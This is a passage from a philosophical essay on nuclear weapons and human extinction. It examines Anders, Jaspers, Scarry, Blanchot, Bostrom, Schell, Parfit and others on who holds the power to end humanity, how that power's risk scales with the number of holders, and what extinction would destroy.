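Dupuy answered with a different way of thinking about time. In ordinary deliberation, people choose among many possible futures. In what he called projected time, there is only one future, and it must be one that would still come about after people had foreseen it and reacted. A catastrophe that people are certain to prevent fails this test, as the paradox shows. So does a future of guaranteed safety, because people who believed in it would stop taking care. He argued that a future passes the test if the catastrophe remains in it as an accident with a very small weight. Because the catastrophe is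 part of their future, people stay on guard, and so it almost certainly doesn't happen. He thought nuclear deterrence had worked in roughly this way, less through anyone's threats than through the constant possibility that events would get out of control.

This removes the contradiction but creates another problem. Ordinary risk analysis already deals with very small chances of an accident, and Dupuy started from the premise that people don't find such chances believable. To move them, he needs them to feel that the catastrophe is certain, but to be consistent, he needs them to remember that it isn't. One person may be able to hold both attitudes as an exercise, much as a pilot rehearses a crash. It is harder to see how a government could ask this of a whole population without misleading it. Dupuy's proposal is arguably a more definite method for imagining catastrophe than Anders's, but it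 works less well as a theory about what the future contains.

### Whether fear moves people to act

Psychologists have tested frightening messages since the 1950s, usually about smoking, disease or road accidents. The largest review, *Appealing to Fear* by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues (2015), combined 248 samples totalling more than 27,000 people. Frightening messages had a small effect, changing attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations compared with milder messages or none. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who got the frightening message would score higher than someone who did not about 58 per cent of the time. The reviewers found no circumstances in which such messages generally backfired.

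This counts against the view that fear usually produces denial. But the messages worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger, and more reliably when people had to act only once, such as by getting vaccinated. Someone afraid of lung cancer can stop smoking, while someone afraid of nuclear war can vote or march but will seldom learn whether it made any difference. Health campaigns therefore provide the least evidence about the situation Anders and Jaspers had in mind, in which people were supposed to become frightened first and find out what to do afterwards.

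*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) presents an economic model which suggests that believing in the danger could itself be harmful. The model starts from the familiar idea that people care less about later benefits partly because they may not live to enjoy them. It gives each person a constant yearly chance of dying, and humanity a constant yearly chance of extinction. To a purely selfish person the two risks are interchangeable. But someone who cares about their descendants can partly make up for their own death by having children, and in a population of constant size the children fully replace the dead. Nothing replaces humanity if it goes extinct, so that risk remains a reason to discount the future.

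At an extinction risk of 0.1 per cent a year, a benefit that arrives in 50 years keeps about 95 per cent of its present value. At 1 per cent, it keeps about 60 per cent. A person who comes to believe the higher figure has less reason to save, plant forests or make other long-term investments. Growiec and Prettner conclude that a greater threat of extinction weakens the incentive to prevent it, and offer this as one reason societies spend so little on preventing catastrophes.

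The model is purely theoretical and uses no data on how people behave. It leaves out every other reason for impatience, and its results depend on people's beliefs about the risk, which may be far from the truth. More importantly, the model treats the chance of extinction as fixed, so nobody in it can do anything to prevent extinction. Growiec and Prettner do allow one exception, which is that people might support a measure if they believed it would lower the risk, and would then become more patient again. This is a large exception because the purpose of prevention is to lower the risk.

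At a constant extinction risk of 1 per cent a year, humanity can expect to last about 100 years; at 0.2 per cent, about 500; and at 0.1 per cent, about 1,000. Halving a 1 per cent risk therefore adds 100 years, while halving a 0.2 per cent risk adds 500, so here the greater danger weakens the incentive to act, as the model implies. But a measure that cut the risk to 0.1 per cent would add 900 years if the risk had been 1 per cent and only 500 if it had been 0.2 per cent. Whether a greater danger gives people more or less reason to act depends on what the available measures can do, and people can learn this without becoming more afraid.

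## Who holds the power

The philosophers of the bomb were vague about who would carry out any measure against extinction. They usually wrote "humanity", "man" or "we". These words can refer to humanity as a whole or to everyone alive at one time. They can also refer to the nuclear-armed states and the officials who may order a launch, or to the many people who build, maintain and operate the weapons.

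A generation is the least promising of these candidates. Sidgwick's example of universal childlessness shows that generations had this power before 1945. Most people alive today were born after the first hydrogen bomb, and more than half live in countries without nuclear weapons. The claim that the present generation can end humanity usually means only that somebody in it can.

### The officials who can order a launch

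In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons, and neither Congress nor the secretary of defence has a legal veto. Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the American nuclear forces, told a Senate committee in 2017 that officers could refuse an illegal order but, when asked, said he didn't know exactly what would happen next.

Elaine Scarry, an American literary scholar, wrote about this concentration of power in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She cites President Nixon's remark to members of Congress that he could go into his office and pick up the telephone, and in 25 minutes 70 million people would be dead. She argues that a ruler needs the cooperation of many people to fight a conventional war. Soldiers have to enlist or accept conscription, carry the weapons and go on fighting, and they can refuse at any of these stages. Nuclear weapons allow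 a very small number of people to kill a very large number, so the ruler needs hardly anyone's consent.

Scarry finds two safeguards against this in the American constitution. One is the power of Congress to declare war. The other is the right to bear arms, which she interprets as a way of spreading military power through the population. She thinks nuclear weapons have disabled both, and concludes that a country can't keep such weapons and remain a democracy.

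Scarry's reading of the right to bear arms is unusual, and she probably overstates the importance of soldiers' consent, since most conscripts in the First World War went where their governments sent them. Congress also votes money for the arsenal every year, which is a kind of consent. But consenting to own a weapon is different from consenting to a particular war, and Scarry is right that only a very small group would have a say in that.

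Scarry could accept Anders's argument in the *Commandments* that all human beings are "equally incompetent" where the end of the world is at stake, because people may be equally unfit to use a power that only a few of them have. Anders meant that nobody understands such an act well enough to be entitled to decide on it. He thought politicians and officers had come to control the bomb by an accident of the division of labour, and he denied that any group could claim a monopoly of competence. He concluded that everyone had the same right and duty to give warning.

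Anders wrongly infers that because people are equally unable to imagine a nuclear war, they share equally in the power to start one. He calls the possibility of the apocalypse "our work" and includes the people who control the bomb in the same "we" as his readers. If a president and a shopkeeper are equally unable to imagine such a war, that is a reason to take the decision away from the president, but it doesn't give the shopkeeper a share of the power.

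Even a president holds only part of the power to end the human future. The worst war that climate scientists have modelled requires both the United States and Russia to fire, so whichever country started it would need the other to fire back. That war would probably still leave survivors.

### The co-agent

A president who orders a nuclear strike by telephone still relies on the people who answer the call, and on others who designed, built and maintained the weapons. Anders called such people co-agents. In "Reflections on the H Bomb", he argues that if the bomb exploded, "no one can be regarded as the agent", because so many people, offices and intermediate steps would have contributed, none of them crucial.

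Anders describes two kinds of co-agent. Some are cogs, half active and half passive, who do a small part of the work. Others trigger an effect that was already 99 per cent ready. Each has been trained to do one job conscientiously and has no view of the whole. Anders thought blaming such a person for lacking a conscience would be as meaningless as calling a hand cowardly. In his view, computers make things worse because they calculate the most profitable move from the factors their operators enter, which don't include the continued existence of the world.

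The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, fits this description well. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak, and most of them didn't know what they were making. At Oak Ridge in Tennessee, young women turned knobs to keep the needles on their dials in the right place. They were separating uranium for the Hiroshima bomb, and learned this only after it exploded.

But their case differs from that of an engineer who designs a warhead today and knows what it is for. Anders wrote that traditional ethics had no category for the co-agent, but ethics and criminal law have long had a category for the accomplice, and later philosophers have extended it to very large groups. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz considers the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part. Dresden would have burned just as badly without any one of them, so if people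 are responsible only for the difference they make, none of these airmen was responsible for the fire. Kutz argues that a person is accountable for what a group does when he intentionally takes part in it, whether or not his contribution changed the result. On this view the warhead designer is an accomplice, however small the part he designs, but the women at Oak Ridge were not, because they couldn't intend to help with something they had never heard of.

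Anders would probably have welcomed this conclusion, because he did not want co-agents to excuse themselves. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) describes his hope for action as a wager on a strike, in which people would refuse to make things that could destroy them. This fits the power that workers have, since none of them can start a nuclear war alone but together they can withhold what the weapons need. But a strike by the people who build warheads would leave the existing ones in place, and the military can replace a single person who refuses to operate them. In 1973 Harold Hering, an American air force major training to launch missiles, asked how he could know that an order to fire came from a sane president. The air force took him off the course and later discharged him.

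### The letters to Claude Eatherly

Anders believed that Claude Eatherly, who took part in the bombing of Hiroshima, understood what he had done. On 6 August 1945 Eatherly commanded the weather plane that flew over the city about an hour ahead of the bomber. Reporting the weather was an ordinary task, but his report that the sky was clear enough was also the signal to go ahead. He saw neither the bomb nor its effects.

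*Burning Conscience* (Eatherly and Anders, 1962) contains the correspondence that followed from 1959. In his foreword, the journalist Robert Jungk recounts that after the war Eatherly sent banknotes in envelopes to Hiroshima, forged a cheque for a small sum, and held up cashiers without taking the money. Courts and doctors treated him as ill, and he spent long periods in a military hospital in Waco, Texas, at first voluntarily and later, as Carolyn Taratko writes, against his will.

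Anders offered another explanation in his first letter, dated 3 June 1959. He wrote that people could now be used "like screws in a machine" in actions whose effects they couldn't see and would never have approved, and so become "guiltlessly guilty". He thought this had been impossible in their fathers' time. Anders believed that Eatherly had committed petty crimes because his country praised him for what he was really guilty of, and that he was looking for an offence a court would recognise. He suggested that Eatherly write to the people of Hiroshima for the next anniversary and say that he had not known what he was doing, but knew now.

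Eatherly's reply of 12 June was more political. He thought people would soon have to reconsider how readily they handed over responsibility for their thoughts and actions to a party, trade union, church or state. He wrote that none of these could give infallible advice on moral questions. According to Aphelis, a website that has traced the publication of Anders's texts, Anders's wife Charlotte Zelka translated the *Commandments* into English that year so he could send them to Eatherly.

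Not everyone accepted this account of Eatherly. A writer in The Spectator (1962) thought Anders's philosophy belonged in pulpits rather than in schools of logic, and noted that many well-known opponents of the bomb had lent their names to the book. Two years later the journalist William Bradford Huie went through Eatherly's records for *The Hiroshima Pilot* and concluded that much of the story of his remorse was a legend that grew up long after the war. If Huie was right, Eatherly is poor evidence of how co-agents feel. The moral question about his part in the bombing remains, because it doesn't depend on whether he felt remorse.

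Anders was wrong to think that guiltless guilt was new. Oedipus killed his father without recognizing him, and the Greeks wrote tragedies about it. In *Moral Luck* (1981), the British philosopher Bernard Williams described a more ordinary case, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. The driver feels what Williams called agent-regret, which a bystander does not feel, and we would think less of him if he felt nothing. The phrase "guiltless guilt" fits Eatherly only in part, because he knew he was helping to bomb a city, even if he did not know what weapon would be used.

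The letters also show that Anders didn't believe everybody was equally a cog. He told Eatherly that nobody in Hiroshima would persecute a man who had been a screw in a military machine. But he had contempt for President Truman, who had said in public that he felt no pangs of conscience. He put Truman in the same situation as Eatherly, "if not even in a worse one". With those words Anders conceded that Truman, who gave the order, bore more responsibility than Eatherly, who reported the weather.

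### Whether humanity can decide

Jaspers had hoped that individuals would change and that humanity would then choose to survive. The French writer Maurice Blanchot replied in a 1964 essay, "The Apocalypse Is Disappointing", that there was nobody to make that choice. He calls the ability to destroy humanity "a power that is not in our power". People don't control it and can't even properly will it, because "this humanity, capable of being totally destroyed, does not yet exist as a whole". The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben (2023) quotes the essay at length in *Atomic Warfare and the End of Humanity*.

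Blanchot also criticized Jaspers personally for announcing that the bomb required an entirely new way of thinking, then writing about it in the same language and with the same political opinions as before. According to Ben Ware's *Beginning Again at the End* (2022), Blanchot suspected that Jaspers was less worried about the bomb than about communism. Blanchot thought the threat had at least made the idea of a single human community visible, and that people should now try to build one. He called this future community communist but said little more about it. Ware notes that Theodor Adorno, a German philosopher of the same period, likewise thought that humanity did not yet exist and that the danger of extinction might bring it into being.

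Part of Blanchot's argument plays on two meanings of "humanity", which can mean all human beings or a community that acts together. He concludes that humanity can't be destroyed because it doesn't exist, but this is true only of the community. A war could kill all human beings whether or not they had ever formed a community. His point about agency is stronger, because a decision requires somebody to make it.

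In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that a group is an agent if it can form beliefs and aims and act on them in a reasonably consistent way. It can be responsible if it faces a morally important choice, can judge the options, and controls which one it takes. Voting alone does not guarantee consistency. Suppose a council of three will retaliate only if an attack is real and retaliation would save lives. One member believes both, another believes only that the attack is real, and the last believes only that retaliation would save lives. A majority believes each condition holds, but only one member believes both do. The council will therefore retaliate if it votes on each condition separately, but not if it votes directly on whether to retaliate. To be an agent, it needs a procedure for settling such conflicts.

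Governments, armies and the companies that make missiles have such procedures, but humanity as a whole does not. The closest thing it has is probably the United Nations, where 122 states, a majority of the world's governments, voted in 2017 to adopt a treaty that bans nuclear weapons. None of the nine states that have nuclear weapons has joined the treaty or given up its weapons.

Agamben draws a stronger conclusion than this supports. He argues that Jaspers's argument fails because the decision lies with individual heads of state, not with humanity, and people can't change their politics by becoming aware of a power they don't have. But people can be aware that a few others have the power to kill them all, and this is a very good reason to change their politics.

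Individuals can still be to blame when there is no group agent. In a 1970 article, "Can a Random Collection of Individuals Be Morally Responsible?", the American philosopher Virginia Held imagined strangers who come across a man trapped in a collapsed building. They could free him, but they disagree about how, and he dies. Held thought they were responsible for failing to form a group that could decide on a method, even though they might not be responsible for failing to free him, since as a crowd they could not decide. Applied to the bomb, her argument is a modest version of what Blanchot wanted. People may have a duty to create institutions that could choose survival on everyone's behalf, though strangers in a street can organise much more easily than eight billion people whose governments distrust one another.

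### Objections to a universal "we"

In 1946 an American officer, Commodore Ben Wyatt, asked the 167 inhabitants of Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to leave so that the United States could test atomic bombs there. He told them it was for the good of mankind, which to them meant the good of other people. Over the next twelve years the United States exploded 67 nuclear bombs in the islands, including Bravo, which persuaded many people elsewhere that humanity was in danger. Some Bikinians moved back in the 1970s, but the government removed them again when tests found that they were absorbing too much radioactive caesium from their food.

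Some critics argue that talk of a common power hides unequal responsibility. The Marshall Islanders did not help to build any bombs, yet "we" counts them among the people who did. An article by Müller in *Utopia Inverted* (Müller and Mellor, 2019), a journal issue on Anders, considers Anders's insistence on "we" in the light of postcolonial criticism of "the human". Many writers make the same complaint about the Anthropocene, a name for the present age as one in which humanity has become a dominant geological force. Ware objects to the suggestion that the whole species is equally responsible for damaging the Earth. Andreas Malm and Alf Hornborg reported in *The Geology of Mankind?* (2014) that the richest 7 per cent of people produced half of all carbon dioxide emissions at the start of this century, while the poorest 45 per cent produced 7 per cent.

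For many peoples, the end of the world has already happened. Thomas Lynch writes in *A Political Theology of the World That Ends* that the arrival of Europeans in the Americas ended many Indigenous worlds, and that so many people died that the global climate probably cooled. Kyle Whyte, a Potawatomi philosopher, argued in 2018 that some Indigenous people already live in what their ancestors would have regarded as a dystopia. In their editorial for the journal issue *Thinking with the End(s) of Worlds* (2022), Jenny Stümer and Felicitas Loest take up the geographer Kathryn Yusoff's charge that talk of the Anthropocene shows a sudden concern about environmental harm to white communities, after black and brown communities had long suffered such harm in the name of progress.

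These were not human extinctions, since a people whose world has ended in Lynch's sense may have descendants who can remember, object and rebuild. But the history counts against the idea that before 1945 everybody could take the future of their community for granted. It also gives reason to be suspicious of arguments that claim to speak for everyone. Davidson (2024), in *The Apocalypse from Below*, reports the criticism that warnings of a climate apocalypse often make this claim while expressing the fears of prosperous people in rich countries. He would not give up such warnings, but he thinks they are easier to defend when oppressed people make them than when powerful people do, because they can then help the oppressed to understand their position and see new political possibilities.

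The Indian historian Dipesh Chakrabarty, who had helped to develop the postcolonial criticism of universal history, defended a limited "we" in "The Climate of History" (2009). He accepted that rich countries and capitalism had caused most of the warming, but argued that a history of capitalism could not fully explain the danger, because warming threatens conditions that all human life depends on under any economic system. He proposed a "negative universal history", in which people share a sense of catastrophe but no identity or purpose. He added that the rich and privileged could not escape this crisis.

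Malm and Hornborg replied to Chakrabarty that there would be lifeboats for the rich as long as there were human societies. They are probably right about climate change, because people with money can move, build sea walls and buy food. Their objection fails for human extinction, which by definition leaves no survivors. Chakrabarty's argument therefore applies better to the power to end humanity than to climate change, which he was writing about. Lynch suggests a physical version of the argument when he points out that everyone alive carries traces of the nuclear tests.

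Chakrabarty establishes that all people would be victims of the same catastrophe. People who face the same death share an interest in preventing it, but this doesn't mean that they jointly caused the danger or can act together. A war that ended humanity would have killed the Bikinians along with the families of the officers who moved them, but the Bikinians would have had no part in causing it.

### The arithmetic of many holders

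If separate actors hold the power, rather than humanity as a whole, the risk depends on how many of them there are. Suppose that each of *N* actors independently has the same chance, *p*, of causing a given catastrophe in a year. Each refrains with probability 1 − *p*, so all of them refrain with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. The chance that at least one acts is therefore 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If nine actors, the number of nuclear-armed states, each carry a risk of 0.1 per cent a year, the total risk is about 0.9 per cent a year. If a thousand actors are each ten times safer, at 0.01 per cent, the total is about 9.5 per cent. Over ten years, the risk is about 9 per cent with the nine actors and 63 per cent with the thousand. These inputs are invented, but they show that spreading a dangerous ability to more people can increase the total risk even if every new holder is more careful than the old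 ones.

The formula assumes that knowing what one actor does would not help predict what the others do, but nuclear-armed states are not independent in this way. If all nine would act in the same crisis and only then, the yearly chance that at least one acts is 0.1 per cent, not 0.9. But one state's weapons can also frighten another and make it more likely to strike, which raises *p*.

The American political scientist Kenneth Waltz argued the opposite in 1981, that the gradual spread of nuclear weapons might make war less likely because states that have them are cautious with one another. In terms of the formula, he was claiming that *p* falls as *N* rises. For a tenth nuclear state to leave the total risk unchanged, the average chance per state would have to fall by about a tenth. This is possible, but the average would have to fall again with each new state, and a single reckless state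 can outweigh several cautious ones.

### Well-meaning mistakes and easy weapons

The probability *p* includes the chance of an honest mistake as well as of malice or madness. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) showed that the same problem arises among people who all mean well, because the decision falls to whoever most overestimates the value of acting. For example, twenty laboratories might each be able to publish instructions for making a dangerous virus. Publishing would do more harm than good, but each laboratory has to judge this for itself and has a 5 per cent chance of judging wrongly. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least one publishes is about 64 per cent.

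They proposed that people in this position should try to do what the group would decide, even when they privately disagree. If the twenty laboratories took a majority vote, the chance that eleven or more would independently make the same mistake would be less than one in a billion. But a vote would protect them much less if they had all read the same misleading paper.

States use the same idea when they require several people to agree before a launch. If two officers must both turn a key, and each would wrongly do so one time in a hundred, an accident should happen only one time in ten thousand. But this works only if the officers decide for themselves. Officers who obey the same false order without question provide no more protection than one, which is a practical reason to worry about Anders's co-agent. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov decided for himself. When his computers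 showed a handful of American missiles, he told his superiors that it was a false alarm, partly because he thought a real attack would involve far more. Safety depends both on how many people can start a catastrophe and on how many can stop it once it has begun. Scarry wants more people to be able to stop it, while the thousand-actor example is a warning about how many can start it.

Bostrom extended the argument to technologies that don't yet exist in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He asked what would have happened if physicists had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass. Some of the billions of people able to make one would have wanted to use it, and no ordinary police force could have stopped them all. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, it will at some point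 produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless people change how the world is governed. At present, he argues, states can't reliably prevent small groups from breaking the law, there is no effective way to solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy everything.

Bostrom's hypothesis concerns devastation, which he defines as any event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or the loss of half the world's economic output for more than a decade. It therefore includes events short of human extinction. It also does not follow from the arithmetic alone, because a large *N* is dangerous only if the weapon is powerful, easy to make and hard to defend against. No known technology combines these properties as fully as his imaginary bomb.

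Bostrom considers remedies that are themselves alarming. One is surveillance that could catch anyone who starts to build such a weapon, perhaps through a device everyone would have to wear. Another is a global authority able to control states. He recognises that these measures could support a tyranny, and he weighs that cost without proposing them as a programme. They would reduce the number of people who could start a catastrophe, but they would give enormous power to whoever did the watching, which would bring back Scarry's problem on a world scale.

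Governments have so far relied mainly on controlling materials. A nuclear bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are made in large, expensive plants that inspectors can look for without watching everybody. This is one reason nine states have the bomb and no private person does. Controlling materials offers little help against a weapon that people could make from common ingredients and published instructions.

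## What would be lost if humanity ended

A weapon that killed everyone would cause about eight billion deaths and prevent all later births. Most writers who thought about the bomb believed that preventing those births made extinction worse than the deaths alone, but they disagreed about why. Some thought past lives would lose their meaning, while others counted the people who would never exist as part of the loss.

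### The second death

Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, separated the two losses by imagining two catastrophes. In one, a nuclear war kills billions of people but leaves a few million alive on a habitable Earth, which their descendants may one day repopulate. In the other, a substance escapes into the environment and sterilises everyone but does them no other harm. Nobody dies early, but humanity ends when the last people die of old age. Schell called the death of humanity a second death, separate from the deaths of individuals. A nuclear war could cause both at once, and he feared that people overwhelmed by the first would never notice the second.

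According to van Munster and Sylvest, two scholars of international politics, Schell came to regard extinction as a defining feature of the nuclear age. He thought nobody before his time had asked what unborn generations mean to the living, because no earlier generation had been able to end the species, but Sidgwick had asked the question decades before the bomb. Sidgwick imagined a generation that refuses to have children, which differs from the sterilised generation Schell imagined mainly in having a choice.

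### Whether the past would be lost

Anders thought extinction would affect the past as well as the future. In the *Commandments*, he describes mankind as spread over time as well as over the globe. He argues that if the living die, past people die with them, because nobody will be left to remember them. He imagines a door in front of us inscribed "Nothing will have been". In his 1956 essay on the hydrogen bomb, he writes that the past would die a second time, and asks how something merely past would then differ from something that had never existed.

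Anders arrived at this idea by thinking about fame. People have always known they would die, but they assumed the human world would continue, so some hoped to live on through their reputations. He compared the famous to ship's passengers in the *Arabian Nights*, whom everyone aboard admires but nobody on land has heard of, because nobody there knows the ship exists.

Taken literally, Anders's claim that a forgotten past would be the same as no past at all is false. He argues that nobody could tell the two apart, but what happened does not depend on what people can find out. Aikichi Kuboyama, the radio operator of the *Lucky Dragon*, died in 1954, and that will remain true even if nobody is left to know it. Most people who have ever lived left no record or memory of themselves, yet a woman who broke her leg 20,000 years ago felt pain. If forgetting could cancel the past, a murderer could undo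 his crime by killing every witness and burning the files, a conclusion Anders, who wrote about the death camps, can hardly have intended.

He wrote that the forgotten past will have been "as though it had never been". He could defend this by saying he meant only that the past would make no difference to anyone. That is true, but only because nothing would make a difference to anyone after extinction.

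A more modest version of Anders's point survives the objection. The significance of some actions depends on what others do later. Whether masons who lay foundations have begun a cathedral or a ruin, for example, depends on whether somebody finishes the building. Later generations can also complete a proof, correct a slander, keep a promise to the dead or apologise for a massacre. Extinction would not change any past event, but it would put an end to all of this. The loss is real, though smaller than Anders claimed, because the value of much of the past, such as a meal that friends enjoyed in 1650, does not depend on what happens later.

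### Sacrifice and remembrance

Hans Morgenthau made a related argument about individual deaths in "Death in the Nuclear Age", an essay in the American magazine *Commentary* (September 1961). In Bousquet's summary, Morgenthau thought people had found three ways to bear the knowledge that they will die. They could believe in a life after death, though he thought modern secular societies had lost this faith. They could take some control of death by choosing it, through suicide or sacrifice for a cause. Or they could leave behind works, children and a civilisation that would remember them. He argued that nuclear war would take away the second and third.

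Arms Control Wonk's *From Here to Eternity* (2018) reprints Morgenthau's argument that a sacrifice has meaning only if one identifiable person decides to make it, as Socrates did when he drank the hemlock. People who burn with millions of others, he argues, have made no such decision. His example of remembrance comes from the *Iliad*, where Achilles avenges Patroclus and Priam mourns Hector. If everyone who could remember Patroclus and Hector had been killed with them, Morgenthau writes, the two men would have died "not like men but like beasts".

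Neither argument depends on extinction. The people who died in the firebombing of Tokyo in 1945 hadn't chosen to die either, and the rest of Japan survived them. Destroying Troy and the Greek camp would have been enough to kill everyone who remembered Hector, and massacres have done much the same to many villages. Most of what Morgenthau describes is a familiar evil of mass killing, which extinction would take to its limit, though he insisted that nuclear death differed in kind. Some people would probably survive a nuclear war, and they would remember at least some of the dead.

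He also seems to be wrong about what gives a sacrifice its meaning. If a woman drowns while pushing a stranger's child to shore and nobody ever finds out, her death still had a point, because the child lived. Extinction would remove the people for whose sake others gave their lives. A soldier who died in 1944 so that later generations could live in freedom would have secured that freedom for a much shorter time than he hoped. This loss seems worse than the loss of fame, though it does not cancel the freedom people have already enjoyed.

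### Why the living need successors

An article in The New Republic describes Schell's second death as a threat to the unborn and to the memory of everything that ever was. Schell connects the two using an idea from Hannah Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958). Arendt distinguished each person's private realm of thoughts and pleasures, which ends at death, from a "common world" of cities, institutions, arts and sciences. People enter the common world at birth and leave it at death, and she thought politics was impossible unless they expected that world to outlast them. Schell also quotes Edmund Burke, the eighteenth-century conservative, who called society a partnership between the living, the dead and the unborn, because no single generation can achieve the partnership's aims. Burke was thinking of institutions and property as the inheritance, but Schell adds that under the nuclear threat,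 the heirs are also part of what each generation has to pass on.

In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), the American philosopher Samuel Scheffler examined what the end of humanity would mean for a single life. By "afterlife" he means other people's lives after one's own death. He asks readers to suppose that they will live to a normal age, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. In a second scenario, taken from P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, everyone has become infertile. Nobody dies early in either scenario except the people still alive when the asteroid hits.

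Scheffler predicts that many people would lose interest in much of what they do. Someone looking for a cancer treatment that is decades away would have little reason to continue. He thinks people would also lose interest in work with a less obvious goal, such as writing history or composing music, because this work belongs to traditions that they expect others to carry on. Yet most people keep working even though they know they will die. He concludes that in this respect the existence of future strangers matters more to people than their own survival does.

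This prediction about psychology could be wrong. In a reply printed in the same book, the philosopher Susan Wolf suggests that people might recover from the shock and find that caring for one another gave them enough reason to go on. The argument also depends on people knowing what is coming. If everyone died tonight without warning, the cancer research would fail, but nobody would have despaired about it beforehand. Scheffler gives the living a strong reason to want successors but explains less about what extinction itself would destroy.

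Scheffler's argument doesn't depend on very many successors either. He discusses Alvy, the boy in the film *Annie Hall* who stops doing his homework because the universe is expanding and will eventually break apart. Audiences laugh because the end is billions of years away. A few centuries of successors would probably be enough for most human projects, so on Scheffler's grounds it matters a great deal whether humanity lasts another 300 years, but rather little whether it lasts a thousand or a million.

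### Counting the people who would never live

Schell refused to quantify the loss. He argued that standards such as usefulness, justice and beauty apply to things within human life and depend on people to apply them, so they can't measure the worth of humanity as a whole. Imagining an outside intelligence that regrets our absence would be inventing a survivor. But people alive now can judge extinction in advance, just as a woman can judge that her death would be bad though she won't be there to judge it afterwards.

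Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, estimated how many future people would never live if humanity ended. He was answering people who saw little difference between a war that killed several hundred million and one that killed everybody, since the second would kill only about ten times as many. He assumed a constant population of about five billion, lifespans of about 100 years and a future of about ten million years, which he took as typical for a successful species. That gives 100,000 successive lifetimes with five billion people in each, or 500 trillion people yet to come, a million times the 500 million who might die in a smaller war.

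The result depends mostly on how long humanity would last. With today's eight billion people, the same calculation gives 800 trillion, but it gives 80 trillion if humanity lasts one million years and only 80 billion if it lasts a thousand. Sagan also assumes, without argument, that preventing a life is as great a loss as ending one. Anders would have rejected the calculation because he denied that deaths can be added. But if deaths can't be added, it is hard to explain why killing everyone is worse than killing one person, which may be why Anders looked for the extra loss in the past.

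Sagan thought the loss could be measured by more than the number of people. He also mentioned culture and science, the evolutionary history of the planet, and the significance of ancestors who had contributed to their descendants' future. The last is close to the part of Anders's argument that withstands criticism.

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the British philosopher Derek Parfit asked readers to compare peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Nearly everybody would rank these from best to worst in that order. Parfit then asked whether the difference between peace and the 99 per cent war is greater than the difference between that war and extinction. He expected most people to say yes, but he believed the second difference was very much greater, because the Earth would remain habitable for at least another billion years and civilisation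 was only a few thousand years old.

If only deaths count, Parfit is wrong. The first war would kill 7.92 billion of eight billion people and extinction would kill the other 80 million, so the first gap is 99 times the second. Counting prevented births can reverse this result. If humanity would otherwise last a million years at its present size, about 80 trillion people are still to be born. If the survivors of the first war took a thousand years to restore the population, that war would cause 7.92 billion deaths and prevent at most 80 billion births, a loss of about 88 billion lives. Extinction would prevent nearly 80 trillion more births, roughly 900 times that loss. The two gaps would be about equal if humanity lasted only about eleven centuries after the recovery.

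Parfit's conclusion can hold even if future people count for less. If preventing a life were only a thousandth as bad as ending one, the first gap would equal about 8 billion deaths and the second about 80 billion.

The survivors' prospects matter more. Suppose they had only a 10 per cent chance of recovering, and would otherwise have few descendants. Then the war that kills 99 per cent of people would destroy nine-tenths of the expected future, and extinction would destroy only the remaining tenth. Counting future lives supports Parfit's judgement only if the survivors are more likely than not to recover. They probably are, but there is little evidence for this.

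Parfit thought his conclusion would also appeal to people who care more about science, art and moral progress than about the number of happy lives, because the greatest achievements in these areas might still be to come. Russell had cited such achievements in his broadcast, and Nick Bostrom later made lost potential central to his definition of existential risk.

### What ordinary people think

In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber tested Parfit's guess about most people's judgement. They surveyed about 2,500 people, made up of members of the British and American public and students in Britain. In the main experiment, British volunteers ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that killed 80 per cent of people and one that killed everyone. They then said which of the two gaps in badness was greater. The researchers counted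 people as finding extinction "uniquely bad" if they chose the gap between 80 and 100 per cent dying.

Only about 23 per cent found extinction uniquely bad, which supports Parfit's guess. Other volunteers answered different versions of the question. When the victims were zebras, the share rose to about 44 per cent. When the catastrophe sterilised people and killed nobody, as in Schell's example, it was about 47 per cent. It was about half when people were reminded to consider the long-term consequences and told that humanity could recover from the smaller catastrophe but not from extinction. The share was highest, at roughly three-quarters, when the researchers added that any surviving humanity would have a very long future, better than the present in every way.

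Schubert and his colleagues concluded that people focus on the immediate deaths and don't think about the future unless prompted. The sterilisation result fits this conclusion well, because that scenario removes the deaths that would otherwise hold people's attention. They also surveyed people recruited through groups concerned with existential risk, and a large majority found extinction uniquely bad without being reminded of the future.

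The unprompted majority had not necessarily made a mistake. In the basic version, the first gap contains four times as many deaths as the second, so anyone who thinks only deaths matter should choose it. About half the volunteers still chose it after the reminder. Some of them may have doubted that the future would be good, which would explain why the promise of a better world changed so many answers. But that promise ignores a real uncertainty, since nobody can guarantee that the survivors of a catastrophe would build such a world.

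### Whether anyone would be wronged

Schell asked against whom the crime of cancelling the unborn is committed, and wondered whether we should picture them lined up in a sort of fore-life, waiting to get in. Philosophers with person-affecting views reply that nobody is waiting, and that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. The Canadian philosopher Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are neutral about making happy people. On person-affecting views, people who never exist aren't deprived of anything, so the 80 trillion missing lives add nothing to the loss.

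One reply starts from a child whose life would be nothing but pain. Almost everyone thinks a couple have a strong reason not to conceive such a child, even though no one is spared if they don't. If a merely possible person's misery can count against creating her, it seems arbitrary that her happiness can't count in favour.

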